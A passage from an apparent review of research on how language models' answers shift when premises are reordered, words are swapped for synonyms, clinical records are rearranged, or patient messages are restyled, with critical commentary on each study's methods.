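| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples what he has left and changes it all into $5 bills. The loss of 10 bills on the way home appears only at the end of the text. The correct calculation subtracts those 10 bills first, so 50 becomes 40, then 20, then 60, which makes 240 five-dollar bills. All four models failed on this version. The published wrong answer subtracts the 10 bills last, giving 290. Of GPT-4-turbo's errors on problems it had solved in their original order, 45% came from ignoring the order of events in this way. Another 15% occurred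 when the model reached a quantity before the sentence needed to calculate it.

These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. To help rewrite the problems, the researchers ran a program that tried different orders until one made a model fail, and they could use that order if it preserved the answer. This is close to deliberately searching for worst cases, which is what distinguishes an attack from a harmless edit, and it could explain why GPT-4-turbo's flips went almost entirely in one direction. Some of the rewritten problems are also harder for people. Readers expect a story to give events in sequence, and only the phrases about getting home show that Thomas's loss came first.

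Other tests from the same period do not consistently favor one order. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% on one type of inference, but GPT-4 Turbo did worse with that order. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling a set of witness statements raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. GPT-4o worked from top to bottom in both versions, and in a published example the shuffled order happened to suit that approach. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the models tested less likely to commit fallacies common in people.

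### Shuffled premises and newer models

The closest test of newer reasoning models is in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Jiang and Zhai describe a queue of 4 to 1,024 people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", always in random order, and ask the model whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other.

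Shuffling the statements a second time changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This compares two random orders, so it doesn't measure how much the models would gain from a sorted list. Rewording the statements as well as shuffling them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

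The results for GPT-5.4 are more informative on that point. It answered 77.1% of the original questions, which have shuffled statements, correctly with no reasoning, 97.7% with low reasoning effort and 99.9% with high effort. Sorting the statements could raise the high-effort score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so long reasoning seems to remove whatever harm the shuffling does on this task.

However, the task is easier than Chen and colleagues' puzzles. It requires no proof, and because the person at the front is never behind anyone, a single statement about either end of the queue is enough to answer the question. Longer reasoning also has limits. In a separate test with a queue of 2,048 people, which also presented the statements differently, GPT-5.4 on high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded version. Qwen3.5-27B was right at least 99.6% of the time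 when it finished reasoning, but many attempts reached the 24,000-token limit, which reduced its overall accuracy to 87.0% on the original wording and 79.1% on the reworded version.

A model can cope with any order of premises and still represent the orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this in 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The problems listed rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant ones and asked for G(F(3)). Tao presented 100 problems in the same 50 orders and compared how far apart the average representations of the different orders were with how much the representations varied between problems within one order. The higher the ratio of the first to the second, the more distinctly a model represents order.

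More accurate models had higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task. In the version with the longest chain of rules, the link was no longer statistically significant after Tao accounted for model size. This correlation doesn't show that representing order helps, but it is a reason for caution about methods that try to make a model ignore order altogether, since a model may need a rule's position to find it again.

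### Restructured sentences and synonyms

Phrases within a sentence can also change places without changing the meaning. Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of reordering phrases and replacing words with synonyms on 23 models. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (free-text answers about clinical cases, which another model marks against guidelines).

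To restructure a sentence, they first ran a parser, a program that identifies the subject, object and other grammatical parts. Fixed rules then determined which changes were possible. For example, a sentence can become passive only if it has a direct object. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to make the chosen change while keeping the content. It changed "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea" to "The idea was proposed by Abraham Maslow" and moved the rest of the sentence to fit. The same model chose the synonyms in the other condition.

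| Benchmark and measure | Loss with synonyms | Loss with restructured sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, overlap with the right answer in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammatical structure. The evidence comes mainly from MMLU, because the two losses are close on SQuAD. But some of the MMLU synonyms changed the question. In the published example about Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and "Homeostatic regulation" became "Equilibrium regulation". The model was instructed to keep technical terms, but it replaced these. The new options could also puzzle a student who knew the subject, so part of the 7.72 points may reflect damaged questions.

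The same problem could help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. Replacing the term "hierarchy of needs" with synonyms removes a useful clue for a model that knows the term, but doesn't affect a model that was already guessing. Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 25.7% on the original questions, lost 0.9 points to synonyms, while GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 86.1%, lost 9.7. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

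Restructuring had a small effect on average scores but could change rankings where scores were close. Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both of the other benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD, although its score fell slightly.

The small effect in English may not extend to languages with freer word order, such as Hindi and Malayalam, where speakers often move phrases for emphasis. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) divided each sentence of the GSM8K problems into phrases and shuffled the phrases, without letting any cross a conjunction or punctuation mark. All six models lost accuracy. On the Hindi problems, with written-out reasoning and no worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.6% to 25.4%. In many of the errors, the model attached a number to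 the wrong person or thing.

It is less certain that the shuffled problems kept their meaning. A Gemini model rated their quality, and the researchers used several language encoders to measure how similar they were to the originals. With one encoder, the controlled shuffles in Malayalam averaged 89.4% similarity and completely random word orders averaged 88.8%, so its scores are poor evidence that the controlled shuffles preserved the meaning.

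### Answers that survive destroyed word order

When shuffling destroys the meaning of a text, a model should no longer be able to answer from it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether this happens on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled all the words within each sentence and calculated how much of the model's performance above chance remained:

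R = 100 × (shuffled accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three possible answers, chance accuracy is 33.3%. A model that scores 90% on the original sentences and 61.7% on shuffled ones has an R of 50.

The six models in this test, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept between 32% and 52% of their performance on MNLI, a widely used benchmark, and between 2% and 26% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. In earlier work with the same kinds of edits, people found many of the altered items hard or impossible to label.

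To check whether the models recognised MNLI items from their training data, the researchers searched the public training data for two of the models. They found no sign that shuffling lowered accuracy less on items whose text appeared there. They found more support for the explanation that the models use shortcuts in the benchmark. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain after shuffling. A simple classifier given only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the second sentence of each pair got 54.3% of items right. For OLMo 3 32B, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.2 points less on the items this classifier got right than on the others.

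Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also collected 368 new items that no model could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without the usual cues. They removed words from these items rather than shuffling them. When they removed the nouns, all eight models they tested retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deleted "not" along with the other function words, all seven models tested retained more of their performance on the items without the usual cues. Some function words give away the answer, so they can affect a score for a reason that has little to do with grammar.

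Models can also recognise the words of a scrambled text without knowing their order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and asked 12 models to restore them and explain their meaning. The models often explained an expression well but failed to restore it. When they did not write out their reasoning, none restored more than about 31% of the expressions.

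### When an answer should change

A model can have a low flip rate because it correctly treats two versions of a question as equivalent, or because it largely ignores both. Suppose a text contains the sentence "The nurse called the doctor" and the question is who made the call. Changing the sentence to "The doctor was called by the nurse" should not change the answer, but changing it to "The doctor called the nurse" should change the answer from the nurse to the doctor. A model that ignored word order would give the same answer all three times, yet it would look stable in a test that used only harmless edits. Besides giving stable answers when the meaning stays the same, a robust model must change its answer when a change in meaning calls for it.

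Jiang and Zhai's queue questions show how easily agreement between two versions can mislead. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will agree with itself most of the time. If q is the share of "yes" answers, two unrelated answers from such a model agree with probability

e = q² + (1 − q)²

and the corrected agreement is

(observed agreement − e) / (1 − e)

If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82, so an observed agreement of 82% is corrected to zero. Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions of 75.3% of the questions about queues of eight people, but its corrected agreement, averaged over all queue lengths, was 0.00.

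Making a model more consistent can make it less accurate. When Jiang and Zhai switched off selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B, agreement between its answers to the original and reworded problems rose from 81.0% to 93.0%. However, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original wording and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewording, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

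## The order of clinical information in diagnosis

A hospital record usually begins with the patient's history, followed by the physical examination, the laboratory results and the imaging reports. A doctor can read these parts in any order and should reach the same diagnosis. No order is obviously the easiest, because the parts do not form a single chain of deductions, as the premises of a logic puzzle can. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann et al., 2024) tested whether language models also reach the same diagnosis when the order changes.

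### Records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain

Hager and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. They selected 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and whose main diagnosis was one of four diseases. Of these patients, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon).

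To keep the answer out of the records, they excluded patients whose history already named the disease, kept the radiologists' findings but not their conclusions, and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores.

The experiment had two settings. In one, the model started with only the patient's history and had to request an examination, laboratory tests or imaging until it was ready to give a diagnosis. In the other, it received all the relevant information at once. The researchers fully tested three models, Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM, all versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They could not test GPT-4 because the database's rules prohibited sending records to commercial services.

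| Model | Accuracy, all information at once | Accuracy, model requests tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

On a sample of 80 patients, with all the information provided at once, four doctors scored 16 to 25 points higher on average than the models. These models are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

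### Six orders of the same record

Hager and colleagues tested the effect of order in the setting where every model received the same complete information. The history always came first, and each model diagnosed the patients with the examination, laboratory results and imaging in all six possible orders. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences between orders.

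The table shows the disease with the largest spread for each model. The last column converts that spread into how many more patients the model diagnosed correctly with the best order than with the worst.

| Model | Disease | Spread in points | Difference in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | pancreatitis | 18.0 | 97 of 538 |
| OASST | cholecystitis | 7.9 | 51 of 648 |
| WizardLM | cholecystitis | 5.4 | 35 of 648 |

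The best order for each model varied by disease. Hager and colleagues argue that doctors would therefore have to guess the disease before choosing an order, which defeats the purpose of asking for a second opinion.

This argument assumes that some orders really are better for a given disease, and the smaller spreads are weak evidence of that. If moving the blocks flipped 20% of the results at random, equally often in each direction, the best and worst of six orders would differ by about 3 points on average with 648 patients, and by about 5 with 257. The best order would also vary from disease to disease. Part of WizardLM's 5.4 points could come from such flips. They would still be a problem for the individual patient, but doctors could not avoid them by choosing a better order.

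Llama 2 Chat's 18-point difference is too large to explain in this way. In the same experiment, Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it received only the history and laboratory results than when it received the full record. The examination and imaging reports seem to have interfered with its use of the blood tests, and the amount of interference may have depended on which block came last. The format of the replies may also have contributed. Chat broke the required format for almost every patient in this setting, and a different order could have changed how often the marking program recognised a diagnosis.

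### Asking for the "final", "main" or "primary" diagnosis

Hager and colleagues also changed the instructions but not the records. For each change, the table shows the largest gain and the largest loss, in points, among 12 combinations of model and disease.

| Change to the instructions | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Main diagnosis" instead of "final diagnosis" | 7.0 (Chat, diverticulitis) | 10.6 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |
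| "Primary diagnosis" instead of "final diagnosis" | 8.7 (Chat, pancreatitis) | 5.2 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |
| No medical terms in the system instruction | 6.2 (WizardLM, diverticulitis) | 3.5 (OASST, pancreatitis) |
| No system or user instructions | 5.1 (Chat, cholecystitis) | 16.0 (Chat, pancreatitis) |

Removing the instructions is more than a surface change, but "final", "main" and "primary" should all lead to the same answer here, because the researchers selected patients whose first listed diagnosis was one of the four diseases. Reordering the blocks affected WizardLM least of the three models, yet changing one word lowered its score on cholecystitis by 10.6 points. A model's resistance to one kind of perturbation therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

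Hager and colleagues wrote out the American abbreviations to make the records clearer for the German doctors in the comparison, but found that the models did worse with the expanded text.

### When moving a fact changes the case

The reordering by Hager and colleagues is close to harmless, because swapping the laboratory and imaging blocks keeps every fact and its meaning. They used only the first result of each laboratory test, so that the results would describe the patient before treatment, and they kept the imaging reports in chronological order within their block.

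The history may have limited the effect of the other blocks because it came from the discharge summary, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that models diagnose patients much more easily from benchmark summaries than from a reconstruction of what was known on arrival. If Hager and colleagues' histories contained hindsight, it could have guided the models towards the right disease in all six orders. Order could then have a larger effect in a record written as events unfold.

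Moving events within a history is more likely to change its meaning than moving whole blocks. "She had a fever. She started an antibiotic" suggests an infection and its treatment. Swapping the sentences suggests that the antibiotic may have failed or even caused the fever. If the events are dated, as in "Fever on 3 May. Antibiotic from 4 May", both orders describe the same course of events, so the change is harmless.

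The dates must also be precise enough to show which diagnosis came first. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) found that 83.3% of the diagnosis pairs it examined in MIMIC-IV had tied dates when only the week of each diagnosis was recorded. For those pairs, shuffling the record would destroy the only remaining evidence of their order.

### Shuffled events with and without dates

*Effects of Temporal Information Structure on Causal Explanations* (Jeong, Jeong et al., 2026) varied the order of information and its dates separately. The models had to explain a trend in public health, so the results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. But the study tested the recent models GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, along with the open-weight Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

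Each model received the yearly rate of new lung cancer cases in the United States from 1975 to 2023 and 764 statements about events such as smoking policies and screening programmes. It had to divide the period into phases, select five of the statements and use them to explain why the rate rose or fell in each phase. The statements were in chronological or shuffled order, and had correct years, wrong years or no years. Each model completed the task 20 times for each of the six combinations, and another model marked the 600 explanations.

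When the list was shuffled, the models used more of the statements they had selected, but their explanations accounted less well for the direction of the trend. They used the fifth statement in 94.0% of explanations with shuffled lists and 73.3% with chronological ones. The causal score, which measures how well an explanation accounts for the trend's direction on a scale from 0 to 2, fell by 0.10 with correct years, 0.14 with no years and 0.26 with wrong years.

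The condition with correct years is the fairest test of a harmless reordering, because the years preserve the sequence of events. The loss in that condition was small but statistically significant, so order still affected the models' performance when the years were stated.

The benefit of shuffling is limited. The score for using evidence counts how many of a model's own five choices appear in its explanation, so a model could score well with five poor choices. When Jeong and colleagues analyzed each condition separately, the gain was significant only in the condition without years. They also appear to have used a single random order throughout, so the results may partly depend on which events came first.

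The causal score may also be unreliable. A human reviewer gave the same score as the marking model to 84 of 120 explanations, and the average difference between their scores was 0.15 points, more than the loss with correct years. Random marking errors should mostly cancel over hundreds of explanations, but a consistent bias toward some kinds of explanation would not. The score also seems to depend little on historical accuracy. With events in chronological order, 17.8% of the explanations for falling rates received a low score when the years were correct, but only 11.3% did when the years were wrong.

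### Tests with later models

No one appears to have published a repetition of the six-order experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) rebuilt the full records from the same database by simpler means and found that every model tested was at least as accurate with them as with the original version. That comparison concerns the extraction method rather than the order of the facts, but the work should make the original experiment easier to repeat.

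*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a simpler reordering, in notes about children with suspected appendicitis. The researchers divided each note into two blocks and swapped them, which kept the facts and avoided the incoherence of shuffled sentences. Llama 3.1 8B was right 47.5% of the time on the swapped notes, and several other models scored close to 50%. A model that can't recognise appendicitis will score about this badly in any order, so the change from the original notes is better evidence of sensitivity to order than the low scores the paper cites. The paper's own system, which combines a language model with a conventional machine-learning model, lost 5.2%.

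The evidence on changes in the format of a record is more reassuring. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested the Decision2Care system on Hager and colleagues' four diseases and several others. Leaving out the reference ranges of laboratory tests but keeping the flags that mark abnormal results changed its accuracy by 0.2 points. Without the flags, accuracy fell by about 2 points, to 84.4%. The flags carry useful information, so this loss is not purely an effect of format.

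### Information revealed in stages

Many clinical tests of language models reveal a case in stages, and their results can look like effects of order. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025), models first received the history and examination, then basic test results, then specialised tests. On complex cases, Claude 3 Opus improved from 42.2% to 54.5% and then 78.4%. Each stage added facts, so the improvement shows the value of more information and isn't evidence about order.

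Other staged tests give the model the same facts by the end but ask for a diagnosis along the way. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), an early laboratory result could make a model commit to an answer immediately, while a later one sometimes allowed it to correct itself. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models generally did better when they gathered facts in the order of the clinical pathway, although asking for the right facts mattered more.

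The largest difference comes from *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), which presented the same facts from 100 cases in a good order and in the reverse of that order. The score fell from 70.3 to 44.3 when the order was reversed. However, the score appears to combine the model's performance over successive steps. If so, an order that leaves the decisive fact until last would score badly even if the final diagnosis were the same. The result is useful for designing a system that asks questions one at a time, but it can't be compared with the spreads in Hager and colleagues' experiment, where the model reads the complete record before it answers.

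### Instructions written by medical staff

Hager and colleagues wrote their own variations on the instructions, but Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) collected theirs from potential users for *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*. They hired 20 medical professionals, including doctors, nurses and medical writers, and kept the instructions of the 12 who completed every task to a good standard. There were ten classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, and six extraction tasks, such as listing the drugs in a note. They tested seven models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, three of which had extra training on medical text.

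On some classification tasks, the gap between the best and worst instructions reached 0.6 in AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in earlier experiments. Since the maximum is 1, the worst instruction in these cases must have scored at most 0.4, below the chance level of 0.5. For extraction, the largest gap was 0.4 in F1 score, which also runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct items that the model found with the share of its listed items that were correct.

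The method may have widened these gaps. The researchers limited the instruction, note and reply to 2,048 tokens in total, so they divided long notes into chunks and counted a note as positive if the model answered yes for any chunk. If a model wrongly answers yes for 5% of chunks with one instruction and 15% with another, the chance of at least one wrong yes in a ten-chunk note rises from 40% to 80%. Some test sets were also small, with only 86 patients for five of the classification tasks.

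The general models usually did better than the medical models derived from them, and the medical models were often less consistent. Medical training may have weakened their ability to follow varied instructions, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

The choice of instruction also affected how well the models predicted death for different groups of patients. With some instructions, the AUROC of Asclepius, one of the medical models, was up to 0.35 lower for non-white patients than for white patients. This gap needs to be tested on a larger sample, because only 49 of the patients were non-white and a few wrong predictions could produce a big difference.

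### Reworded and restyled questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) is the most recent test of reworded medical questions, but its evidence is weak. Alkaeed replaced medical terms with synonyms or changed the sentence structure in 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical examination questions. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and two versions of BERT trained on medical text. GPT-3.5 gave a valid response to 99.2% of the original questions, 96.1% of those with synonyms and 94.2% of those with restructured sentences. Alkaeed concludes that models often break down when the structure changes, but these drops are small, and a valid response may still be wrong. The other main scores measure how similar a reply is to a reference text, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

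Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". Similarly, *GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark with its own set of rewordings, substitutes "kidneys not great" for a reduced eGFR, a measure of kidney function. A doctor might well say that, but it is less precise.

*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it scored the diagnoses themselves. The researchers took 512 cases from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and removed the answer options so that the model had to name the disease. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrote each case in an informal clinical style, with hesitations, incomplete sentences and mixed abbreviations. One case, about a 61-year-old man two weeks after a heart procedure,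 now began "So, we've got a 61-year-old gentleman". A separate version kept the original sentences but replaced words with abbreviations from clinical notes.

The table shows the accuracy drop in points for six of the nine models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, rewritten | Drop, abbreviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.9% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
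| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Seven of the nine models lost between 2 and 4 points on the rewritten cases. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, had the largest loss, so medical training again gave no clear protection. Cai and colleagues report that several of the losses are statistically significant, but their test seems to count three runs over the same 512 cases as 1,536 separate results. MedGemma's loss would not be significant under the same test if each case were counted once. The similar losses across seven models are stronger evidence than any single comparison.

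A clinician compared 51 of the rewritten cases with the originals and judged every pair equivalent. But the published example changes more than style. The original gives a creatinine level of 4.2 without comment, while the rewritten version calls it "quite high", which gives the model part of the interpretation.

A program inserted the abbreviations by matching words, and it turned "Two weeks" into "ll wks" and both "physical" and "physician" into "phys". Few doctors would write "ll wks", so these abbreviations may have caused larger losses than ordinary ones would.

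The largest drop in the paper, 9.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, came from adding ten irrelevant sentences about matters such as the patient's hobbies. Those sentences add content, so they don't count as a harmless edit. Cai and colleagues also replaced every character of those sentences with a space, which left ten long gaps in each case, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.0%, almost exactly its original result. In Brittlebench, runs of spaces lowered the same model's score by 9.4 points. Brittlebench's spaces could fall inside words, while those in the clinical cases fell only between sentences, so the position of the spaces probably matters more than their number.

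## The style of patient messages and the treatment advice models give

Cai and colleagues tested models on rewritten exam cases that still read like a clinician's account, and the models only had to name a disease. Patients describe symptoms in their own style, and many mainly want to know whether they can wait or should see a doctor. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has run three successive studies of whether the style of a message changes the advice models give on that question.

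### Nine edits to a patient's message

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues used 61 questions about invented cancer patients, whose records GPT-4 had written, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They excluded illnesses that depend on the patient's sex, then edited each text in nine ways.

| Edit | Method |
|---|---|
| Typos | insert or replace a letter at 3% of positions |
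| White space | insert one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions |
| Upper case, lower case | convert the whole text |
| Exclamation marks | replace the full stops |
| Uncertain language | Llama 3 8B adds words such as "maybe" and "I think" |
| Colourful language | Llama 3 8B adds words such as "wow" and "really" |
| Gender swapped, gender removed | Llama 3 8B changes "she" to "he" or "they", and so on |

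In one case, a patient asks about a rash on her arms and legs. The uncertain version begins "I think I've developed a rash", and the colourful one begins "Oh god".

The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The prompt told each model to answer as a doctor, and each replied to every message three times. Llama 3 8B then answered three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised a visit to a clinic or hospital, and whether it called for a medical resource, such as a test, a scan or a referral.

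Because the models sampled their tokens at random, the researchers subtracted the changes they found between repeated runs on the original message:

excess change = changes after the edit − changes between runs on the original

If repeated runs disagree on 20% of messages, and the edit changes the advice on 27%, the excess is 7 percentage points.

### How often the advice changed

The table shows the excess for the question about managing at home, in points, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages. "Less care" means a model newly advised the patient to stay at home. The last column is the remainder, assuming both published rates count the same cases.

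| Edit | All changes | Towards less care | Towards more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.93 | 6.52 | 6.41 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 3.01 | 6.77 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 2.67 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 4.31 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 6.05 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.23 |
| White space | 6.40 | 3.55 | 2.85 |
| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 0.81 |
| Upper case | 5.43 | 3.57 | 1.86 |

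Every edit changed the advice more often than repeating the question did. Lower case moved the advice mostly towards staying at home, while typos and uncertain language moved it mostly away from it. Gourabathina and colleagues emphasise the loss of care, but the changes on this question went in both directions.

The shift towards less care is more consistent on the question about visits. Adding white space increased changes from "visit" to "no visit" by 3.95 points, but changes in both directions together rose by only 0.94 points, so changes towards a visit must have become rarer than they were between repeated runs. The same pattern appeared with seven of the nine edits.

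The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts. Overall accuracy against these answers did not change. But wrong advice to manage at home increased by 1.8 to 5.9 points, depending on the edit, so other errors must have become less common. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would miss this shift, which matters because a patient wrongly told to stay at home may come to more harm than one who makes an unnecessary visit.

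The researchers repeated the test without random sampling, which should have made the size of the effect clearer. They report that 24% of recommendations changed, assuming that none would change without an edit. But their table also lists 24% for the unedited messages, and between 24.0% and 32.5% for the edited ones. If the table is right, the edits raised the rate by at most 8.5 percentage points, and upper case had almost no effect.

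The researchers also asked the models to diagnose 1,333 written cases. They presented each one as a plain description, as a conversation with one or several questions, or as a summary of the longer conversation. Each of seven edits lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points in every presentation. The average loss was 7.5 points with the plain description and 7.6 with the longer conversation, which does little to support the paper's conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The losses are also suspiciously uniform. In the plain description, swapping the patient's gender and putting everything in lower case each lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. As with GPT-5 in Brittlebench, something other than the edits may have differed between the runs.

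### Women, men and guessed gender

The added typos and stray spaces represent patients with limited English or little computer experience, and the added uncertain language represents patients with health anxiety. Nobody from these groups wrote the messages, so the experiment measures the effect of the edits and only suggests how such patients would fare.

The study could compare women and men directly because the original texts usually state the patient's gender. After most edits, the models changed their advice about visits more often for women, and more often wrongly told women that they did not need a visit. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. When white space was added, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men.

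The published example of the white-space edit makes that last figure hard to trust. Besides extra spaces, the text contains the word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman. In the example of gender removal, the gender entry in the record similarly changes from "Female" to "male" instead of disappearing. These could be isolated mistakes, but if they occur throughout the data, the white-space edit also gave the models contradictory information about the patient's gender.

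Women and men in the data also had different illnesses, which may explain a gap in the advice they received. The same problem affects another finding. The researchers removed the gender from each text, asked the models to guess it, and found gaps in advice between patients the models took for men and those they took for women. The paper attributes these gaps to the models' perception of gender. But the best model guessed right only 55% of the time, and the guesses seem to have depended on the type of case. None of the cancer patients that GPT-4 took for women received advice to act urgently.

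### Medical students read the same texts

"I think I've developed a rash" expresses some doubt about whether there is a rash, and a doctor might reasonably respond to it differently than to "I've developed a rash." A change in a model's advice could therefore be a sensible response to a change in the case. Doctors also disagree with each other about identical texts, so perfect consistency is too high a standard. For both reasons, people need to judge the same messages as the models.

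*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected such judgements on 800 texts. Of these, 500 were 100 patient messages in five versions: the original, an uncertain one, a colourful one and two gender versions. The other 300 were 100 clinical cases in three formats: the original description, a conversation between two AI agents, and a summary of that conversation. Three people answered the three treatment questions for each text, and nobody saw two versions of the same case. The 36 readers, whom the paper calls clinicians, were medical students. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a larger version of Palmyra-Med, and this time they answered yes or no directly.

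The students often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only about 0.2 to 0.4. They recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always called for a test or other resource.

With advice this one-sided, the average recommendation could hardly move. The researchers therefore measured stability with mutual information, which expresses how much the answer on the original text reveals about the answer on the edited one:

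MI = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Mutual information between the answers on the original text and the answers on the edited text was higher for the students than for the models on nearly all questions and edits. The paper concludes that gender and style affect models more than people.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. For a reader who never changes an answer, it is 1 bit if they say yes to half the cases, but only 0.14 bits if they say yes to 2%. The models' one-sided answers would have produced low values even if no edit had changed their advice. A count of changed answers, adjusted for disagreement between readers, would have been a fairer comparison.

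For the new formats, Gourabathina and colleagues did count changes, and the students changed their advice about 20 percentage points more often than the models did. The students recommended self-management over 30 percentage points more often after reading the summaries than after reading the original descriptions. Different students read each version, so some of the changes reflect disagreement between them, but that alone would not move the average so far in one direction.

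The students may well have been right to change their advice. In the conversations, the AI patient revealed only what the AI doctor asked about, so alarming details could be left out, and the summaries were no more complete. If they were right, the models' advice stayed steady because it did not account for the missing details.

### The clinician filter, step by step

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, replaced the students with ten physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and the medical model MedGemma 27B. Even this study includes no model released in 2026. For each text, they took the majority answer from three runs, which limits the effect of random sampling.

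The edits changed only gender and tone, and the tone edits were milder than before. GPT-4o rewrote the messages, with instructions to add at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence.

To separate sensitivity to wording from real changes in a case, the researchers applied a filter:

1. Three physicians read the original text and answer a question, such as whether the patient can manage at home. Their majority answer counts as correct.
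2. Three physicians who have not seen the original read the edited text and answer the same question.
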